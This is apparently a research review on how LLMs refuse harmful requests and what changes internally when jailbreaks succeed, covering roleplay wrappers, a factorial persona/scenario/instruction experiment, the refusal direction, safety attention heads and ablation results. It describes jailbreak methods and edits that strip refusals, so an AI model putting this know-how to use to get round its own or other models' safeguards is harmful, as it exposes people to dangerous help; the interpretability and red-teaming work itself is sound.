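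Another approach keeps the request fixed and changes the reason for asking. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* took 24 requests with both innocent and harmful uses, such as getting into a locked phone, and gave each an innocent context, a harmful one or none. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 33% of the requests with the innocent context, 62% with none and 71% with the harmful one. The request has the same words each time, so its vocabulary can't explain the difference. A believable professional context ought to change some answers, so a roleplay wrapper may remove some refusals by giving the model a fair reason to answer.

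### The same request, plain and wrapped

Comparing a plain request with its jailbroken version requires the original request to remain intact inside the jailbreak. Roleplay wrappers easily meet this requirement, but many other attacks don't. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested 12 jailbreaks but trained its method on only five for this reason.

Chowdhury and colleagues put each request into four settings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise in which security staff play the attackers, and a historical case study. On average, these settings cut refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5 refused none of the requests in the academic setting but 17.3% in the historical one, while Qwen3 refused none in any setting.

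The wrappers also reduced refusals of harmless requests. Gemma refused 18.1% of the plain harmless AdvBench twins and less than 1% of the wrapped ones, so the wrappers partly make refusal less likely in general. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, resisted better. Under the red-team wrapper, it still refused 64.8% of the AdvBench requests, though its harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%.

The range of refusal rates on plain requests depends partly on how refusals are scored. Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests according to the keyword screen, but 98.8% according to a language-model judge in a later experiment on about half of the requests. The answers came from separate runs, but a gap this large probably means that the screen missed many of Gemma's refusals.

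The wrapped prompts for three of the models also lacked the one-line system message that the plain prompts had, and other research suggests that this could affect safety behavior. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, found that adding any system message, whether about safety or just helpfulness, reduced compliance with unsafe requests by 2–16%. Removing the chat-template tokens increased compliance by 8–30% in Llama 2 and Gemma, although Llama 3 was robust to this. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), removing the default system message weakened safety more than adding a simple roleplay prompt did.

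Dropping the system message could therefore have made the roleplay effect look larger than it was. In their next experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues handled the system message the same way in every version of the prompt. The average refusal rate across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, so the missing message can't account for most of the effect.

### Each segment present or absent

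The next experiment separated the persona, the scenario and the response instructions. The researchers included or left out each segment, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. They kept the request the same in every version, along with the wording and order of the remaining segments.

This is called a factorial design. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt lead a model to misbehave, also used one. It paired both harmful and safe documents with two kinds of framing, one neutral and one that tells the model to continue in the same way. Each safe document was within two words of its harmful partner's length. The roleplay experiment has no such control for length, because none of its eight versions replaces a missing segment with neutral text.

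The table gives the rate of harmful compliance in each version, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

| Other segments in the prompt | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Response instructions | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and response instructions | 65.8% | 80.2% |

Consider the column without a persona. The scenario alone adds 5.4 points to the bare request, and the response instructions alone add 12.5. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give 13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5 = 31.8%. The actual figure is 65.8%. The extra 34 points are an interaction, which means that the effect of one segment depends on whether another is present:

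(65.8 − 26.4) − (19.3 − 13.9) = 34.0

The result is similar with Qwen3 included. Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the response instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the response instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and the interaction was 35.0. If each segment had been tested alone, none would have seemed to matter much.

With a persona present, the interaction between the scenario and the response instructions is −9.2 points in the four-model average, so together they add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. Odds, the ratio of harmful to other responses, are less sensitive to ceilings. Measured in odds, the scenario has a small effect alone and a larger one in combination with either or both of the other segments. Using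 the averages in the table, it multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.5 alone, 5.4 with the response instructions, 4.7 with the persona and 3.9 with both.

### Does the persona do the work?

The persona does not fully explain why these attacks, often called persona jailbreaks, succeed. Prompts with no persona segment reached 65.8% harmful compliance. Adding the persona to the other two segments raised the four-model average by 12.4 points, but the persona alone made little difference.

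However, the persona added 31.2 points when the scenario was present and 24.5 when the response instructions were. The persona and the other segments may be partly interchangeable as ways to present the request as part of a legitimate job.

Removing the persona text may not remove the persona. The response instructions in the red-team wrapper still refer to a simulation when the other segments are gone, and a model could infer a role from that. A scenario about an attack exercise also implies that somebody is playing the attacker. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the removed sentences, and it can't show whether the model took on a character without being given one.

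Another limit is that the segments always appear in the same order. The persona comes before the request, and the response instructions come last, just before the answer begins. The larger effect of the response instructions could come from what they ask for, from being the most recent text, or from the detail they demand, which makes an answer more likely to count as harmful help. Reordering the segments would help separate these explanations, though some segments would then read oddly.

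The persona result is also the least secure of the three. Judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, about 16%. Suppose all the uncertain labels, and all the labels for responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help, were wrong in the least favourable way. Adding the scenario to the response instructions would still have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the response instructions to the scenario at least 17.9, but the persona effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, but the usual 95% interval for the persona effect, 10.8 to 14.0 points, ignores labelling errors and is much too narrow to represent the overall uncertainty.

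Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, tested a very different persona and also found little effect on harmful help. Persona text alone reduced GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of harmful answers only rose from 4.8% to 5.0%. In the four-wrapper study, the persona alone reduced refusals only from 78.0% to 73.3%, so how much a persona lowers refusal seems to vary enormously with its wording. Refusal was also a poor guide to harmful help within the factorial experiment. The refusal rate was 23.6% with persona and scenario and 23.7% with scenario and response instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% and 65.8%, respectively.

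### Which requests count

To study what changes inside a model when a wrapper works, Chowdhury and colleagues began with the requests that the model refused without a wrapper. They put a request in the refusal-reversal group if the model did not refuse the wrapped version, and in the retained-refusal group if it did. Each benign twin went into the same group as its partner. The reversal group includes answers that gave no harmful help, because the only criterion was that the model no longer refused.

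Many studies have only the first of these groups. For each model and attack, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) collected 100 pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applied the same filter to about 10,000 attack prompts, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 8B. A pattern found in these pairs might be what made the attack work, or it might be present in every attack prompt, including those that failed. The few requests that pass the filter may also be unusual, for example because the model was already close to answering them without the attack.

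The retained-refusal group addresses this, since its prompts have the same wrapper and a different outcome, but effective wrappers leave it almost empty. On AdvBench, the academic wrapper reversed 453 of Llama's refusals and left 4, while the historical wrapper reversed 393 and left 64. Qwen3 had no retained refusals at all. The researchers checked their comparison by requiring at least 10 retained refusals per wrapper, which left two wrappers for Llama and Qwen2.5 and one for Gemma. The comparison therefore relies mostly on the weaker wrappers, and the two groups still contain different requests.

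Chowdhury and colleagues used about a quarter of the pairs for discovery, a quarter for checking the fixed choices and half for the final test, to keep the choice of components separate from the test of them. This separation is weaker than it looks because most of the test pairs had been used earlier and because the benchmarks repeat themselves. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of AdvBench requests are near-identical to at least one other under a strict similarity threshold. Under a looser one, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of school maths problems of the same size. Near-duplicates can therefore fall on both sides of a split. Chowdhury and colleagues treated requests with shared text as one family when they calculated their intervals, but their 258 test pairs still formed 257 families, so requests that differ by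 a few words seem to have counted as separate evidence. The number of independent tests is probably well below 258.

### Matching tokens between prompts of different lengths

Even the shed request and the paired request about a lost key would differ in length. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore averaged activations over all the tokens of a request, and patched only at the assistant-start tokens. These number from three in Gemma and Qwen2.5 to seven in Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, because its template then includes an empty reasoning section.

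This kind of patching can't test what happens at the wrapper's tokens. If a head acts at the word "burglar", the experiment can detect it only through its effect on the end of the prompt.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) compare prompts of different lengths by dividing each prompt into spans that have the same role in every example, then searching for circuits over spans instead of individual tokens. They call the division a dataset schema, and a language model can write and apply it. For roleplay, natural spans would be the persona, scenario, request and response instructions. This should work well for comparing two personas in the same wrapper. It helps less for comparing a wrapped prompt with a plain one, because the plain prompt lacks some of the spans.

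### Safe questions that sound dangerous

A benign twin can match its partner in topic and grammar but differ in vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse words with openly criminal associations, such as "steal", which real attackers would rarely use. If the twin drops those words, the difference between the two prompts' activations may reflect alarming language as much as harm.

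*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten types of 25, and 200 clearly unsafe contrasts made by slightly editing them. One safe question asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and its contrast asks about killing a person. Both use the word "kill", so a component that responds equally to the two is probably responding to the word. Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe questions.

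Some of the questions involve fiction, which makes the results relevant to roleplay. Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its original system message, and it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a dangerous phrase in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in a video game. It refused 38% of all the safe questions with the system message and 14% without it. GPT-4 refused 6.4% overall but 52% of the privacy questions about fictional characters. These are old models, but the results show that mentioning fiction does not automatically reduce refusal, even when the fiction is what makes a question harmless. Roleplay wrappers also give the model a role in the fiction or a task to complete within it.

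Having both safe and unsafe prompts also lets researchers distinguish a model that refuses more often from one that is better at recognising harm. Signal detection theory does this with two numbers. If H is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, F is the rate on safe ones, and z converts a rate to its position on a standard bell curve, then

discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

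A model that refuses 90% of unsafe prompts and 10% of safe ones has a discriminability of about 2.6 and a criterion of 0. If the rates rise to 98% and 31%, discriminability is still about 2.6, but the criterion falls to about −0.8. The model refuses more of both kinds of prompt but is no better at telling them apart.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied this method to 13 models, using XSTest, HarmBench and a third benchmark. Changing the system message mainly shifted the criterion, with smaller and less consistent effects on discriminability. A roleplay wrapper could also work mostly by shifting the criterion, and the fall in Gemma's refusals of harmless twins is consistent with that. A proper test would put the safe XSTest questions and their unsafe contrasts in the same wrappers and measure both refusal rates. The questions are all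 single sentences, so they would fit most wrappers with little editing.

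## Which parts of a model produce an ordinary refusal?

To work out what a roleplay wrapper disrupts, researchers need to know how a model refuses the shed request without the wrapper. They have found a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal in many models, and several groups of attention heads and MLP layers that help write it. They have not yet traced the whole path from a harmful word in the prompt to the refusal.

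### From a few heads to a single direction

Two members of Arditi's team began in 2023 by patching activations in Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests for how to make something, changing only the object, such as a bomb or a pie. Their refusal score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and looked for places where the copy made the model refuse.

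As expected, patching early layers at the object's position replaced the pie with the bomb, and patching late layers at the last position replaced the answer itself. Patching also worked from about layer 5 to layer 15 at one token in the template text that closes the user's message. Patching in that activation from a harmful run made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, and it named the pie in its refusal. The patch had changed whether the model treated the request as harmful without changing the request's topic.

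The researchers traced most of this signal to attention heads in layers 5 to 10 and selected six. Patching all six produced a half-refusal, in which the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. Doubling the heads' contribution produced a full refusal. Four of the heads also appeared under other prompt templates. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model, one sentence pattern and a handful of sample answers. The differences between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests also pointed in similar directions, so the researchers averaged them into one vector. Adding it at the same token made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie.

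The 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* announced the main result of a project that began as a search for the refusal circuit. Activation patching, path patching and attribution patching gave the researchers the circuit's "rough outlines" but little insight into refusal, so they turned from components to directions. The project's supervisor later described the direction as "a fallback idea". A footnote to the post suggests why the circuit search stalled. The model learns refusal during fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing circuits. If so, refusal may consist of small changes spread across those circuits, and a search for a dedicated circuit would find only fragments.

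### What the refusal direction does

The difference-in-means method gives one candidate direction for each layer and each template token after the request. Arditi and colleagues computed the candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used 32 more of each to choose one. They wanted a direction that suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, and that otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

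"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests whether one direction in a model's activations controls refusal. The tests covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction throughout the network reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

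The researchers ran the edited models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check for general damage. Most scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, for example from 47.1 to 44.7 in Gemma 7B. The researchers point out that this test asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

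A model can also avoid giving harmful answers without the direction. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests with no system message, but to only 22.6% with its default system message, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The researchers speculate that the edit removes the model's learned refusal but leaves its ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to be safe. The Qwen models' default system message has no such guidance, and including it made little difference to their results.

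The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of the edits. The researchers make no claim about what it represents, which could be harm, danger or something with no ordinary name. They also examined only briefly where it comes from. In Qwen 1.8B, they measured how much each attention head's output adds to the direction and selected the top eight heads, all in layers 10 to 14. On ordinary harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request, so they may be carrying information about it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

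The direction may also need to act repeatedly as the model writes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many specialised sub-networks. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass raised the probability of a refusal word, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction at every generated token restored refusal, with a recovery score of 0.65. A patching experiment that measures only the first word could miss a component that has to act at every token.

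### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. The objective also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. On average, the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference-in-means directions did.

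The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Given basis vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, the cone they define contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper-right quarter of a sheet of paper, and (0.6, 0.8) is one of the directions in it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and as the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples had little effect, especially in smaller models.

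Two directions at right angles need not belong to separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation. When the researchers removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence. Directions u and v are independent if, at every layer,

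cos(x, u) = cos(x with v removed, u)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Here x is the activation, and cos measures how closely it points along a direction.

Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one was generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, but weaker evidence that safety training built several separate mechanisms. The researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, and optimisation might find directions that can change the model's behaviour but that the model rarely uses itself. They did show that text in the prompt can suppress one of the independent directions.

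Different directions could also produce different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into groups of sparse features. Strengthening one group on ordinary prompts produced warnings about unsafe content, while strengthening another produced deflections in which the model talked about itself. The two groups might belong to separate circuits or be two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. The paper favours separate circuits, based on ablations at different layers, though the separation was clearest at layer 20 and partly broke down by layer 31. Ablating the content group at layer 31 also turned refusals beginning "I cannot" into third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. A score based on "I" could wrongly count that change of wording as a loss of refusal.

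### Heads that safety depends on

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time. Writing out full answers for every head would have taken about 850 GPU-hours by their estimate, so they scored heads on next-token predictions, which took six. For a harmful request q and a head h,

score(q, h) = KL(predictions for q ‖ predictions for q with h ablated)

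The unedited model nearly always refuses, so the researchers interpreted any large change as a shift towards compliance. They then checked the highest-scoring heads by generating full answers.

Ablating the top head for each request raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat. The share rose from 27% to 55% in Vicuna, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base model. When the researchers ablated the same head for every request, only a few of the 1,024 heads made much difference. They also built groups by adding one head at a time, and small groups had the largest effect. Ablating larger groups often made the model write nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack. Ablating the safety heads only slightly reduced performance on five general tasks.

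The result depends heavily on the ablation method. One method shrinks a head's output to almost nothing. The other makes the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it passes on an average of the prompt. For heads chosen over whole sets of requests, equal attention raised the share of harmful answers by 68 and 63 percentage points on two benchmarks, averaged over group sizes, while shrinking the output raised it by 2 and 0 points. The ten top-scoring heads under each method hardly overlapped.

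Equal attention shows that safety heads can break refusal, but not that they normally produce it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads work by picking out the important information in a request. But if refusal depended on getting that information from these particular heads, silencing them should also weaken it. Other heads might make up for a silent head but be unable to correct a misleading signal from an active one. The averaged signal might also disturb later layers in a way that has little to do with what the head normally does.

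Other searches have given conflicting results about how concentrated refusal is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used the refusal direction to choose heads for ablation and also found that safety depends on a small subset. It proposes a training method that spreads safety over more heads, which suggests that the concentration comes partly from training. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that ablating any of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not reduce refusal, and single-head patches in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests.

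The depth of the relevant heads also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write a direction common to refusing harmful requests and declining questions the model can't answer. The strongest were in the last fifth of the network in the Llama and Qwen models, but between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma. In all three models, ablating the top five weakened the direction more than ablating random heads did, though the paper does not claim to have found a complete circuit.

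### What safety training changes

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights, and nothing else, with those of its base model. The mixed model stayed nearly as safe as the safety-trained model. Safety training may therefore use attention heads that could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and much of what it adds may be in other weights.

Experiments on MLP weights are consistent with this. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights in two model families and found that refusal moved mainly with the MLP layers, particularly layers 8 to 11. The paper notes that this shows where the model stores the relevant information, but not how it computes a refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) found a different distribution across layers in Llama-3.1-8B. It used attribution to select the fifth of the MLP output channels that mattered most for refusal,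 and these were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. *C-ΔΘ* considered only MLP weights, so it can't confirm that they matter more than attention.

### From harm to refusal

Researchers can use sparse features to study the order of events in more detail. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took the features closest to the refusal direction at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and ranked them with attribution patching. They then changed the top features throughout each answer to see whether the model stopped refusing.

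Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the list for every category, while others appeared only for some. Suppressing the shared features produced more harmful answers than suppressing a category's own features, even for requests in that category. They therefore call the shared features "refusal features" and the others "harm features".

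To test whether harm features drive refusal features, they suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the closing template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. The refusal features' activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a random set of features 100 times as large. The probability that the answer would begin with "I" also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. Given these differences, the harm features probably drive the refusal features, at least in part. In the shed example, features for burglary might become active at "locked" and "neighbour's" and then strengthen general refusal features at the end of the prompt.

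The method can only find features near the refusal direction, so it would miss any refusal mechanism that works along a different direction. The labels are also partly a matter of definition, because the researchers called a feature "refusal" if it appeared in all seven lists. They also used sparse autoencoders trained on base models, which generally carry over to chat models but may miss features that appear only after safety training.

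### Is refusal sparse enough to call a circuit?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which components build the refusal direction. In each of four models, they chose the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect. They removed it from the output of each attention and MLP layer before that point, then restored components one at a time for as long as the model kept giving nearly as many harmful answers.

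| Model | Components still edited | Share of earlier components | Effect, compared with editing the residual stream | Harmful answers when only the others are edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The totals include the embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector and was never in the final set. As a control, the last column gives the effect of editing the excluded components. In Gemma and Phi-4-mini, this did almost nothing, so the selected components account for most of the effect. In Qwen3, it had a sizeable effect, so the boundary between selected and excluded components is less clear. The results were otherwise fairly stable. Changing the stopping rules altered the outcome by at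 most five points, and a core of 8 to 12 components remained when the researchers broke ties at random.

The selected components supply only 50–63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from many small contributions. Attention layers make the largest individual contributions and best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. MLP layers tend to write along the direction for both kinds of request, although in Qwen3 two of the selected MLP layers write against it. Siu and colleagues suggest that MLP layers provide a steady signal in favour of refusal, which attention raises or lowers according to the content.

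Cheng and colleagues studied the other half of the path, from the layer where they added a refusal vector through to the model's output. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the vector's effect (900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B). Vectors obtained by three different methods used circuits that overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Steering lost 8.83% of its effect on average when the researchers froze every attention weight at its unsteered value, and 64% when they froze the information that the attention heads pass on.

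This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that safety heads had their effect when their attention changed. But Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token, so a head would pick it up wherever it attended. In an ordinary refusal, some heads must first find the harmful words, and this happens before the part of the network that Cheng and colleagues examined.

Whether these sets count as circuits depends partly on their size. The set in Gemma includes almost half of the earlier components, and each attention or MLP layer contains many heads or neurons. By comparison, the full circuit for the John and Mary task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven groups whose jobs researchers can describe. Siu and colleagues call their sets "mechanisms" and claim only that they are sufficient, not that they are the smallest possible.

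These components are sufficient in the sense that removing the direction from them is enough to stop refusal, which doesn't show that they can produce a refusal by themselves. To test that, a researcher could keep the 13 Gemma components, replace the outputs of the other earlier components with their averages, and check whether the model still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The set also includes no connections between its components. The circuit for steering does include connections, but it begins after the model would normally have detected the harm. The two studies share only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and begin from directions at different layers, so their results can't simply be joined into one path from request to refusal.

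## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

An ordinary refusal seems to develop in stages. Some components pick up the harmful content of a request, general refusal features become active near the end of the prompt, and late components raise the score of a word such as "Sorry". A jailbreak could interfere at any of these stages, and researchers have found changes at all of them. Most of their studies mix several kinds of attack, so roleplay is only one of the types their results cover.

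### The heads that write "Sorry" and "Sure"

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, began at the output. They studied seven attacks on five models: Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. They used direct logit attribution to score every attention head and MLP layer. In the smaller Llama 2, the score was

refusal score = (contribution to "Sorry") − (contribution to "Sure")

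The two words came from the model's own activations. Researchers trained classifiers to tell harmful AdvBench requests from harmless rewrites, converted the direction separating the two sets into word scores, and picked the top word at each end.

Only a few heads had large scores. On harmful requests, head 14 in layer 21 (L21H14) contributed most to "Sorry". On harmless requests, L26H4 contributed most to "Sure". The same two heads stood out in the smaller Vicuna, which shares its base model with Llama 2, so they may have had similar roles before chat training.

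He and colleagues then measured both heads' scores during jailbreak attacks. They divided the refusal head's score by its average on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's score by its average on harmless ones, so 1 is each head's normal level. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama 2, along with the share of attacks that drew a concrete, usable answer to the harmful request.

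| Prompt | Refusal head L21H14 | Affirmation head L26H4 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.0760 | 1.0 | – |
| Plain harmful request | 1.0 | −0.0241 | 0% |
| GCG (an optimised string after the request) | 0.9997 | 0.9819 | 24% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 0.9997 | 0.9810 | 30% |
| ReNeLLM (the request inside a text-editing task) | 0.3816 | 1.0001 | 41% |
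| DeepInception (stories nested inside stories) | 0.0997 | 1.0003 | 36% |
| CodeChameleon (an encrypted request inside a coding task) | 0.4816 | 1.0001 | 37% |
| AutoDAN (an automatically refined persona prompt) | 0.7573 | 0.0202 | 23% |
| GPTFuzz (an automatically varied template) | 0.2817 | 0.0702 | 26% |

DeepInception brings these heads' response to a harmful request closest to their response to a harmless one. The paper's running text once gives DeepInception's effect on the refusal head as 0.9997, which is evidently a misprint.

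He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components. The numbers don't support the claim about refusal, because GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at almost exactly its normal level. Across the five models, the refusal head stayed at 98% or more of that level in 8 of the 35 combinations of model and attack, including four of the seven attacks on the smaller Vicuna. The claim about affirmation is also weak, because AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, the two attacks closest to an assigned persona, barely changed the affirmation head in the smaller Llama 2. A safer summary is that every attack moved at least one of the two heads towards its value on harmless requests.

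A model can also refuse and then comply. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote an apology, then became less active before the model gave the harmful answer. A single measurement at the start of the response would miss this change.

These scores are all attributions. He and colleagues did not ablate or patch either head, so they have not shown that L21H14 causes refusals. That head may only write out a result that earlier layers computed. The scores are also a poor guide to whether a model will give harmful help, since DeepInception reduced the refusal head's score by 90% but succeeded only 36% of the time.

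### Suppressed heads in the early layers

If the late heads' output changes under attack, something earlier in the network must cause the change. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* looks for the cause in the first half of the network. Yin and colleagues took the refusal direction from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and traced it backwards through the attention heads' weights to measure how much each head's output supports it. They scored the heads on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful attacks built from the same harmful requests. They had only a few hundred pairs of a refused request and a successful attack.

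To compare two sets of prompts, they calculated how much a head's scores overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the head's score s on the two sets. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers kept heads whose overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. If the overlap between plain harmful requests and attacks was also below 0.5, they sorted the head by whether the attack lowered or raised its score.

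Yin and colleagues examined 416 attention heads in Llama 3. Under attack, 21 scored lower (the suppressed heads), 17 scored higher, and 80 responded to harm but changed little. The corresponding counts for Llama 2 were 20, 19 and 43 out of 480. In both models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the heads that scored higher were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3, a threshold of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads, and 0.6 gives 45. Yin and colleagues say their main conclusions hold across this range.

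They then tested whether suppressing these heads is enough to stop refusal by giving the models harmful requests with no attack text and pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. The same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen heads produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Sample responses stayed coherent, but the researchers did not test the edited models' general capabilities.

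The random control shows that disturbing just any 20 heads does not bypass refusal. But most random heads probably have little to do with harm, so heads that respond to harm and stay stable under attack would have been a closer comparison. Nobody restored the suppressed heads during a successful jailbreak to see whether refusal came back, so Yin and colleagues claim only that suppression is enough to bypass refusal, not that real attacks depend on it.

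They traced the suppression to the attack text by separating its contribution to each head's output from that of the harmful request. The request had almost the same effect on both groups of heads, while the attack text lowered the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the other group by about the same amount.

Yin and colleagues call the surviving activity in the middle layers "robust harmful features" and built a detector that uses it. The detector averages the strongest signals from a broad set of heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and flags a prompt if the average is high enough. They measured it with macro-F1 (maximum 1), which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless prompts. Over ten benchmarks, the detector averaged 0.888 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier.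 The gain over the model's own refusals was larger in Qwen 7B, from 0.506 to 0.860. On harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, the detector in Llama 3 correctly passed only 41.8%, though the model itself passed even fewer, 32.9%.

### Safety heads against continuation heads

Mixing several attacks makes it hard to tell which part of the text matters. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, avoided this problem by studying one attack and comparing two prompts with the same words. A short phrase that invites an answer is inside the user's message in one prompt and after it in the other. With the phrase after the message, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 16.0% of AdvBench requests, and to 26.0% and 58.0% of requests in two other benchmarks.

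Deng and colleagues used path patching to find heads that account for the difference. They write that they copied a head's output from the jailbreak run into the refused run, but their formula would then give the highest scores to heads that don't matter. They presumably patched in the opposite direction. The most influential heads were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. They set each of the top ten heads to zero in turn, and called a head a safety head if harmful answers became more common without it and a continuation head if they became less common.

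They also amplified both kinds of head. The table gives the rate of harmful answers in Llama 2.

| Benchmark | No edit | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

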